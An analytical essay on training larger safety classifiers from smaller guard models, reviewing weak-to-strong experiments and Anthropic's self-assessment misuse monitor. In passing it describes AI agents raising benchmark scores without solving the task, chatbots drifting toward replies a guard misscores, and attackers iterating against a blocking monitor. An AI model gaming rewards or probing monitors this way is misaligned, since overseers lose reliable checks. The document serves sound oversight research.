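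CARO's own method, which trains a model to reason by analogy with earlier cases, also helped less on unfamiliar data. It raised F1 for pornography by 35 points on the dataset used for training, but by only 7 points on OpenAI's moderation test and 2 on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat average rose by only 1.7 points, even though the score for violence rose from 17.6 to 42.2, because harmless posts dominate that average and the model already classified nearly all of them correctly.

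### A stricter or looser policy

A platform may also change how strictly it enforces a rule. To test this, Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies that annotators graded on five levels of severity. Under the strict policy everything above the lowest level counts as unsafe, and under the loose one only the top two levels do. The unsafe share therefore falls from 50% to 25%, which lowers F1 even for a classifier that flags everything:

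| F1 | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), prompts | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard (8B), prompts | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), replies | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| FlexGuard (8B), replies | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 falls by 16 points, or 19%, from the strict policy to the loose one. The change in the share of prompts that count as unsafe could explain most of this drop. A classifier with a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 0.17 has an F1 of 0.83 when half the items are unsafe and 0.71 when a quarter are, which would account for about 12 of the 16 points. An outdated threshold is not the cause, because Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each policy.

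The results on replies are stronger evidence of a real weakness. Under the strict policy, Qwen3Guard scored only 2.5 points higher than flagging everything, although half the replies are unsafe. It apparently can't separate mildly harmful replies from harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 scored exactly 66.7 under the strict policy on both prompts and replies, which suggests it flagged everything at the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data.

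FlexGuard holds up better, but it had the advantage of training on scores that followed the same severity scale as the test. When the researchers trained the same base model only on safe-or-unsafe labels, its average F1 on prompts was 64.3, compared with 81.8 for the full method. Weak-to-strong training may have the same problem when the teacher's yes-or-no labels describe only one level of strictness. The teacher's probabilities may not help much, since they measure confidence that a rule was broken rather than how serious the harm is. For example, a guard can assign a high probability of a violation to a mild insult.

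### When the student stops following its prompt

Changing the written policy helps only if the model still follows it. Martin and Roger's cyberattack classifier failed to do so in the two ways described earlier. They call it *overflowing* when the classifier applies a wider rule than the prompt states, and *sticking* when it keeps the old rule after the prompt changes.

In both cases, the model inferred its task from the training data instead of the prompt. Every training example came with the same question, so the model could do just as well by ignoring it. The model stuck to its old task only when the new text closely resembled the training text, and not on transcripts of AI agents, which look quite different from cyberattack requests. A moderation team is likely to see this problem at its worst, because it will apply a revised policy to the same kind of posts as before.

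Standard benchmarks may not show that training has made a classifier less responsive to its policy. After training on cyberattack requests, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.856 on a common test of instruction following, compared with 0.854 before. Developers need to edit the policy and see whether the verdicts change. For example, they could add an exception for people who use a slur about themselves, then run both the prompted base model and the trained student on 100 posts that the exception makes permissible. If the base model changes its verdict on 80 of them and the student on only 25, training has made the student less responsive to its policy.

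Martin and Roger's remedy was a second stage of training on ordinary instructions. They had the model itself write the answers so that this stage would not also teach it a new style. Shuffling the instruction data together with the classification data, and giving the classification examples more weight in the loss, also worked. A company that will only ever enforce one policy can skip the instruction training.

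### When the teacher's data differ from the student's

The teacher may also have learned from text unlike the posts it labels. Jeon and colleagues, whose image experiments showed students falling below their teachers, also trained teachers on Amazon reviews by one group of people and used those teachers to label reviews by another group. Students still improved on their teachers, but recovered less of the gap to the ceiling. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the PGR was 0.11, compared with 0.31 when the reviewers were the same. For a pair of Qwen models, it was 0.30 instead of 0.53. The runs with new reviewers had more training examples, so the change of reviewers probably lowered the PGR more than these figures suggest.

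Teachers that differed only in random seed also varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. In the image experiments, teachers that were more accurate on the unfamiliar data tended to have better students. Accuracy on a small labelled sample of the posts the student will train on is therefore a better basis for choosing a teacher than published benchmark scores.

A related problem is *spurious correlation*, where a feature often accompanies a label without determining it. Most photographs of cows show pasture, so a classifier may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. A guard model might learn to treat a dialect as a sign of abuse if most of its training examples in that dialect were abusive. Harmless posts in the dialect would then be a minority group in the training data, and the model would tend to misclassify them.

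Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyse how the size of this minority affects a student that predicts a number. Let the minority's share be $\ell$ in the teacher's training data, $u$ in the student's and $t$ in the test. If the student has plenty of labels and represents the groups quite differently from its teacher, its gain over the teacher is proportional to

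$$k + D\left[(t-\ell)^2 - (u-\ell)^2\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of group-related features mixed into the teacher's representation, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in those features. With $k = 1$, $D = 20$, $\ell = 0.4$ and $t = 0.5$, the result is 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2, a gain, if the student's data have the same minority share as the teacher's. If the student's share is 0.1, the result is 1 + 20 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −0.6, and the student is worse than its teacher however many labels it gets.

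On all four image datasets tested, when the teacher had learned from balanced data, students improved as their own data became more balanced. But when the teacher had learned from biased data, balancing the student's data made the student worse, both on average and on the group with the lowest accuracy. A likely reason is that a biased teacher mislabels many minority examples, so adding more of them adds more wrong labels. A developer who adds posts in a neglected dialect should therefore have people label them.

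Liu, Dong and Lei also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. After the usual training, they retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that limits the influence of any one label:

$$L = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $p$ is 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, while this one gives about 1.4 with $q = 0.7$. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 21% in relative terms. With a biased teacher, it works partly by dropping minority examples, so anyone who tries it on text should check what it throws away. The experiments used only images and trained only the final layer of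 each student.

### Robustness, fairness and privacy

If a teacher has other desirable properties, its student doesn't automatically acquire them. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested four, using a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to teach one with 410 million:

- Robustness to style was accuracy on sentences rewritten in an unfamiliar style, such as Shakespearean English.
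- Adversarial robustness was accuracy on text with small changes designed to cause mistakes.
- Fairness was the gap between the shares of men and women that the model predicted would have a high income.
- Privacy was how rarely the model could complete passages from emails it had trained on.

They compared ordinary training with training that also rewarded the property in question, either for the teacher alone or for both models. The table shows where the student did better than its teacher:

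| Extra training | Style | Adversarial | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Training only the teacher for adversarial robustness raised its accuracy on altered text from 71% to 78%. The student also improved but no longer outperformed the teacher. Training both models worked better, and for fairness and adversarial robustness it lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But with a 70-million-parameter teacher, the student's advantage in adversarial robustness disappeared. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for modern guards.

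Training the teacher for privacy barely protected the student, because the student trains on different text and has more capacity to memorise it. The student reproduced 45% of the tested email text after ordinary training and 44% when only the teacher had privacy training. Training both models for privacy lowered this to 26%, still well above the teacher's 14%. A company that trains a student on private messages therefore has to protect the student directly.

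The income test is also a poor model for fairness in moderation, where the share of violating posts may differ between groups. A better check is to compare false-positive rates across dialects or across the groups that posts discuss, for both the student and its prompted base.

A classifier that withstands prepared examples may still fail against people who study it and adapt. Martin and Roger found that training on requests with inserted text meant to mislead the classifier also protected it against similar text in agent transcripts. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that the attacks in their test targeted other systems, and that their detectors might do worse against attacks aimed at them. A student is also more exposed if its teacher is publicly available, because attackers can search for text that the teacher misses and then try it on the student. Testers should do the same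 before release, and report the student's recall on that text separately.

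## What published experiments have found

In most published experiments, a larger model trained on a smaller one's labels becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Few of these experiments check whether a good prompt would have improved the larger model as much, and hardly any involve content moderation. The closest test on safety classification is *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024), which used two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

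| Experiment | Teacher and student | PGR | Comparison with the untrained base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | GPT-4 family, many sizes | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | Prompts, on 7 of 22 tasks |
| Burns and colleagues, chess puzzles | GPT-4 family, many sizes | From about 0 to above 0.4 | None in the main results |
| Burns and colleagues, preferred chatbot replies | GPT-4 family, many sizes | About 0.1 | None |
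| EleutherAI, language tasks | Qwen1.5 (0.5B), Llama 3 (8B) | Above 0 on all 21 datasets | None |
| Wen and colleagues, preferred chatbot replies | Qwen1.5 (0.5B), Qwen3 (4B) | 0.23 for the best hand-tuned method | A prompted base |
| Ye and colleagues, unsafe prompts | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 0.18 | None |

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and similar subjects, and turned each one into a yes-or-no task with roughly equal classes. Their largest model took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as their smallest. With plain training on a smaller model's labels, the larger models (students) beat the smaller ones (teachers) in almost every combination of sizes. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels that is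 closed by training on the teacher's labels. It was above 0.2 even when the student was far larger than the teacher, and it rose with the size of either model.

The paper is not entirely consistent about the PGR for the widest gap between teacher and student. The introduction gives a typical PGR of about one half when a teacher at the level of GPT-2 labels data for GPT-4, while the results section gives a median of about 0.25 for the smallest teacher and the largest student. These may well be the same pair, since both passages give a PGR of nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss. The lower figure is safer to quote for plain training.

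Moderation teams would usually work with a compute gap much smaller than a factor of ten million. EleutherAI uses the rough rule that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's parameter count, so going from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters multiplies compute by 256.

In the chess experiment, the student was trained to produce the best move in a position, using the teacher's preferred moves as labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were of similar size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the opposite of the result on the language tasks.

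The third task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT. A model that does this is called a reward model, because developers use its scores as the reward when they train a chatbot. On this task, plain training recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and almost never more than a fifth, even when the teacher and student were close in size.

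Burns and colleagues leave open the question of why results were so much worse for preferences than for the language tasks. The answer matters for moderation, which has something in common with both. Recognising a threat is a lot like recognising negative sentiment, and pretraining data contains many examples of each. Applying a platform's rule on borderline insults is more like guessing what a particular group of raters would prefer. I therefore expect results to differ between policies, and a good average to hide poor results on some of them.

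An extra training step that needed no labels improved the preference results. The experimenters first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, including both the better and the worse replies, and then trained it on the weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. A moderation team has a large supply of unlabelled posts and could try the same thing, but it should give the control runs the same extra training.

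### How much a prompt would have achieved

A high PGR may only mean that the large model could already do the task. Burns and colleagues raised this possibility and tested it on seven of their language tasks. They compared fine-tuning on trusted labels with prompting, using either an instruction alone or an instruction with five correctly labelled examples. Both kinds of prompt did badly for most model sizes. Accuracy then rose steeply with size, and for the largest models the five-example prompt was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

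One experiment prompted the student model with five examples labelled by the weak teacher. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, an average of one label in the five is wrong. For the largest students, this prompt worked about as well as plain fine-tuning on the whole weakly labelled dataset, or better.

This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that the labels teach the large model something. If thousands of weak labels improve accuracy only slightly over five, the large model's accuracy must come mostly from what it already knew, and the labels mainly serve to identify the task. The criticism applies to the largest student models, which also have the highest performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks.

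It doesn't explain everything, though, because the quality of the supervision still mattered. Prompts with five weak labels did worse than prompts with five correct ones. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss also generally did better than prompting with weak labels. And prompting may have had an unfair advantage, since the pretraining data probably included many of these tasks in some form.

The original experiments show that a larger student model can outperform its smaller teacher by a wide margin. They don't show whether the student also outperforms a well-prompted base model of the same size, because the comparison with prompting covers only a third of the tasks and reports only averages. The main results also don't include a run where the large model trains on its own labels, so they can't separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of training on the task.

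### Later experiments with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student. The student had a higher AUROC than its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to close. If each model had been equally likely to score higher on each dataset, the student would have done so on all 21 about once in two million tries. The datasets are not fully independent (one appears twice, with and without supporting evidence), but chance is not a plausible explanation.

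The default training in this replication included the confidence loss at a weight of one half, so it differed slightly from the plain method. That probably matters little, since the loss made no clear difference at these sizes. The replication improves on the original experiment by using a teacher and student from different developers, which makes it unlikely that the gains depend on shared starting weights or an identical pretraining history. However, it did not include a prompted base model for comparison, and an 8-billion-parameter model given a decent instruction might also have beaten a fine-tuned model a sixteenth of its size on many of these datasets.

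When Jeon and colleagues used GPT-2 to teach newer models, the larger student in each family recovered more of the performance gap, as in OpenAI's language tasks. With plain training, the average PGR was 0.11 for a Qwen2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.30 for one with 7 billion. For Llama students, it was 0.03 with 1 billion and 0.17 with 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter Llama recovered little more than half as much as the slightly smaller Qwen model, so the choice of base model can matter as much as its size.

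Wen and colleagues revisited the task of predicting preferred replies, and methods tuned by hand still performed poorly. They also tested a base model prompted with a carefully optimised instruction. Most of the baselines scored around 0.2, so the task seems to have been difficult with either prompting or weak labels.

Their AI agents reached a much higher PGR, but this took 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing and model costs. Some of the agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. The gain nearly vanished on a production model, so it is mainly evidence of what intensive search can find with small models.

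#### When teacher and student know different things

These experiments mostly measure the student's accuracy before and after training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) instead examines how much the teacher's knowledge overlaps with the student's. In its example, a base model that is 60% accurate learns from a specialist that is 70% accurate and reaches 75%.

This looks impossible if accuracy is all one knows about the two models. But suppose that their mistakes are independent. Then at least one of them is right on

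$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.88$$

of the questions, which leaves plenty of room for a student at 75%. If the base model is right only where the specialist is also right, the figure is just 70%, and the student would have to get its extra five points from somewhere else, such as averaging out scattered mistakes.

The study tested whether similarity measured before training predicts the gain afterwards. It used four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three students with 7 to 9 billion, and 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. Training used the confidence loss.

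The idea applies well to moderation, where a small guard model may have learned the policy and a large general model may have learned the slang. A developer can check this with only a few hundred trusted labels by counting the posts that only the guard classifies correctly, those that only the prompted base model classifies correctly, and those that both get wrong. If the guard is almost never right where the base model is wrong, its labels will add little.

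### The closest test on safety classification

Ye and colleagues ran the three-model experiment on a safety task in a paper also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy*. GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) learned from trusted labels to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, then labelled training data for GPT-2 medium (355 million). Training ran for up to three epochs, with early stopping.

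They also tried *sampling and voting*. They trained several teachers, each on its own random sample of the training data, and combined the teachers' votes or probabilities into one set of labels.

| | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Several teachers voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |

The student is 2.5 points better than its teacher and more than 11 points below the ceiling. Voting slightly improved both the labels and the student, but the student's lead over its teachers shrank from 2.5 points to 2.3, and the PGR fell too. Ye and colleagues describe this as a further improvement in weak-to-strong training, but the gain came from the better teacher labels.

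Each score is reported without a range across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable a 2.5-point lead is. On a test of 500 prompts, that lead would be about 12 prompts. If the two models disagreed on 50 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

The data are a bigger worry. The 6,421 unsafe prompts come from AdvBench and S-Eval, two collections made to test whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. These collections had too few safe prompts, so the researchers asked ChatGPT, "Could you please write 100 safe and useful prompts for an LLM?" The final dataset has 5,047 safe prompts.

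A classifier trained on this mixture could learn to recognise the kind of prompt ChatGPT generates as useful without learning anything about harm. The mixture contains no safe prompts about explosives or polite requests for something dangerous. Repeatedly asking for 100 prompts also tends to produce the same ones, so near-copies may be in both the training and the test data unless someone removed them.

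The ceiling, GPT-2 medium trained on trusted labels, scored only 86%. It should have scored higher if style revealed the correct label. Either style was a less useful shortcut than it looks, or the score measures something besides classification. In the paper's example, the teacher and the student both fail to recognise an unsafe prompt and answer it instead, so part of the score may depend on whether these small models give a verdict at all.

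This experiment gives modest evidence that a safety classifier can outperform the smaller one whose labels it was trained on, but no evidence about how much it improves on its own base model when prompted. A prompted GPT-2 medium would probably have done very badly because it was never trained to follow instructions, so beating it would not have meant much. A current 8-billion-parameter model can often apply a written policy reasonably well before any classifier training. It would be much harder to beat, and this experiment can't help predict whether a trained classifier would do so.

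The paper's other two tasks are further from moderation. One asked whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question, and there too the student did better than its teacher. The other measured the toxicity of text that the models wrote themselves, where lower scores are better. The teacher's average was 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling's 0.200. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives

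$$\frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} \approx 0.63$$

The published figure is the share of the gap that remained, so the student did better on this task than the paper suggests. However, the task was writing less toxic text, which is a different skill from detecting toxic text.

### Small guards as teachers

A limited search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that used a small moderation model to train a larger one. Such work may exist in papers that describe it in other terms, or inside companies that don't publish it.

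In current practice, larger models usually label training data for smaller ones. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 labels training data for models small enough to run without a graphics processor. The developers kept Llama Guard 3's labels out of their benchmark.

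The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 was one of several candidates for teacher, but it largely failed to use the self-harm and sensitive-information categories. As a teacher, it would have marked many self-harm posts as safe or put them in another category. A larger student is likely to copy this kind of systematic error. Even the 8-billion-parameter model that was chosen had a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of its F1 scores over all categories) of only 0.517.

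#### Is there a gap to recover?

A direct test would also be difficult because small and large guards often perform almost equally well. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 0.6-billion-parameter guard has an average F1 of 88.1 on seven English prompt benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter guard has 90.0, counting the better mode for each benchmark. Both learned from the same labels, so a student taught by the smaller guard could score roughly 90.0 at most, 1.9 points above its teacher.

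A gap that small makes PGR very sensitive to chance, so a test with a larger gap would be better, such as ToxicChat, where the two guards' scores differ by 5.1 points.

Sometimes the larger model scores no higher than the smaller one. In the same report, ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version averages 70.4 and its 27-billion-parameter version averages 70.0. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark that tests guards on safety policies from many domains, found that the 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had a higher average F1 than the 5-billion-parameter one. PGR has no useful meaning for pairs like these, because the larger model trained on good labels is no better than the teacher.

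This may be one reason nobody seems to have published the experiment. A small guard trained on hundreds of thousands of good labels is hardly weak at its task, and anyone who has those labels can train the larger model on them directly. The experiment is more interesting when the guard's original training data are unavailable, or when a team has enough good labels for a new policy to train a small model but wants a better one. Testing this would require training the small teacher on a small trusted set, as OpenAI did, then comparing a large model trained on the teacher's labels with one fine-tuned on the trusted set itself.

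### What this shows about people supervising stronger systems

The experiments were meant to simulate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues warn that the simulation may be too easy, because large models have had little training in imitating small ones and have already learned much from human judgement. For example, simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the 22 datasets, almost certainly appear in some form in the pretraining text, but nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

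The larger model's pretrained knowledge can help a developer who is building a filter. But it also weakens the case for using a small teacher, because the developer can draw on the same knowledge by writing an instruction, which takes almost no effort.

The preference experiment is the most relevant of the three to alignment, because developers steer today's chatbots by training them on human preferences. It also had the worst result. Burns and colleagues conclude that present methods may scale poorly to systems that people can't reliably judge.

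OpenAI's researchers suggest two checks that would make the comparison more convincing. One is to have young schoolchildren label data for today's strongest models, to see whether human mistakes behave like those of small models. The other is to use the resulting classifier as a reward in training another model, to see whether it remains reliable. OpenAI's experiments did not get as far as this second check, which also matters for moderation. The Qwen team has already used Qwen3Guard as a training signal to make a chatbot safer. A chatbot trained this way will drift towards any harmful reply that the guard wrongly scores as safe, so a mistake that is rare in ordinary traffic could become common.

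Results varied a lot between datasets in both EleutherAI's and OpenAI's experiments, so success on one task is a poor guide to success on another. Developers therefore have to test the larger model on each new task, using labels more reliable than the ones it was trained on.

A moderation team can get trusted labels by having its policy staff read 500 posts and decide which of them break the rules. Such labels are not available for a system whose work no person can evaluate. A successful experiment with guard models would therefore be useful to people who build filters, but alignment researchers would learn little from it about how to manage without trusted labels.

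### A model that judges its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to use a large model's knowledge of harm, without a smaller model as teacher. Anthropic's system adds a hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

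Having Claude assess a conversation it has just processed avoids most of the compute that normally makes a large classifier impractical. A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation from the beginning, but Claude still has the results of its processing in memory, so the assessment takes only a short instruction and a few words of output. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, this adds less than 2% to the compute needed to run the model, whereas some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's compute.

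At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude any kind of harm that it misses. Zhang and colleagues do report that the system has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods, including Anthropic's existing filters, had not identified.

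According to 凤凰网, Claude first learned from example assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded a valid format, correct verdicts and categories, and priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. If the reference classifier in the evaluation is closely related to Mythos Preview, the 78% will somewhat overstate Claude's performance.

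Two of the reported results bear directly on whether a small guard could train a larger one:

- Across four model sizes, recall at the same 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The ability to recognise misuse seems to depend heavily on the model that receives the training.
- When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing kind of harm hardly fell. For fraud it stayed above 80%.

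The second result is some of the best evidence so far that safety training can draw out a general concept of harm in a modern model, instead of teaching it one category at a time. Anthropic left the examples out, though, whereas a small guard with a blind spot leaves them in and labels them safe, so the result doesn't show that a small teacher's blind spots are harmless. A student can fill a gap in its training data from what it already knows, but it has a much harder time when hundreds of labels contradict that knowledge. A team that finds a category its small guard can't handle would therefore do better to drop those posts than to keep the guard's labels for them.

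O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects to self-assessment because the model under review is also the reviewer. If a prompt has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, that prompt is still in its context when it judges the conversation. A small external guard understands less, but it has not already been persuaded to help.

A result in 凤凰网 is consistent with this concern but does not prove it. When the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the report, blocking shows attackers which wording was flagged, so they can keep trying until something works. Anthropic instead runs the assessments silently, groups the flags by account each night and passes the worst accounts to its safety staff. An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing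 the recall of self-assessment with that of a separate guard, using only conversations in which Claude had already agreed to a harmful request.
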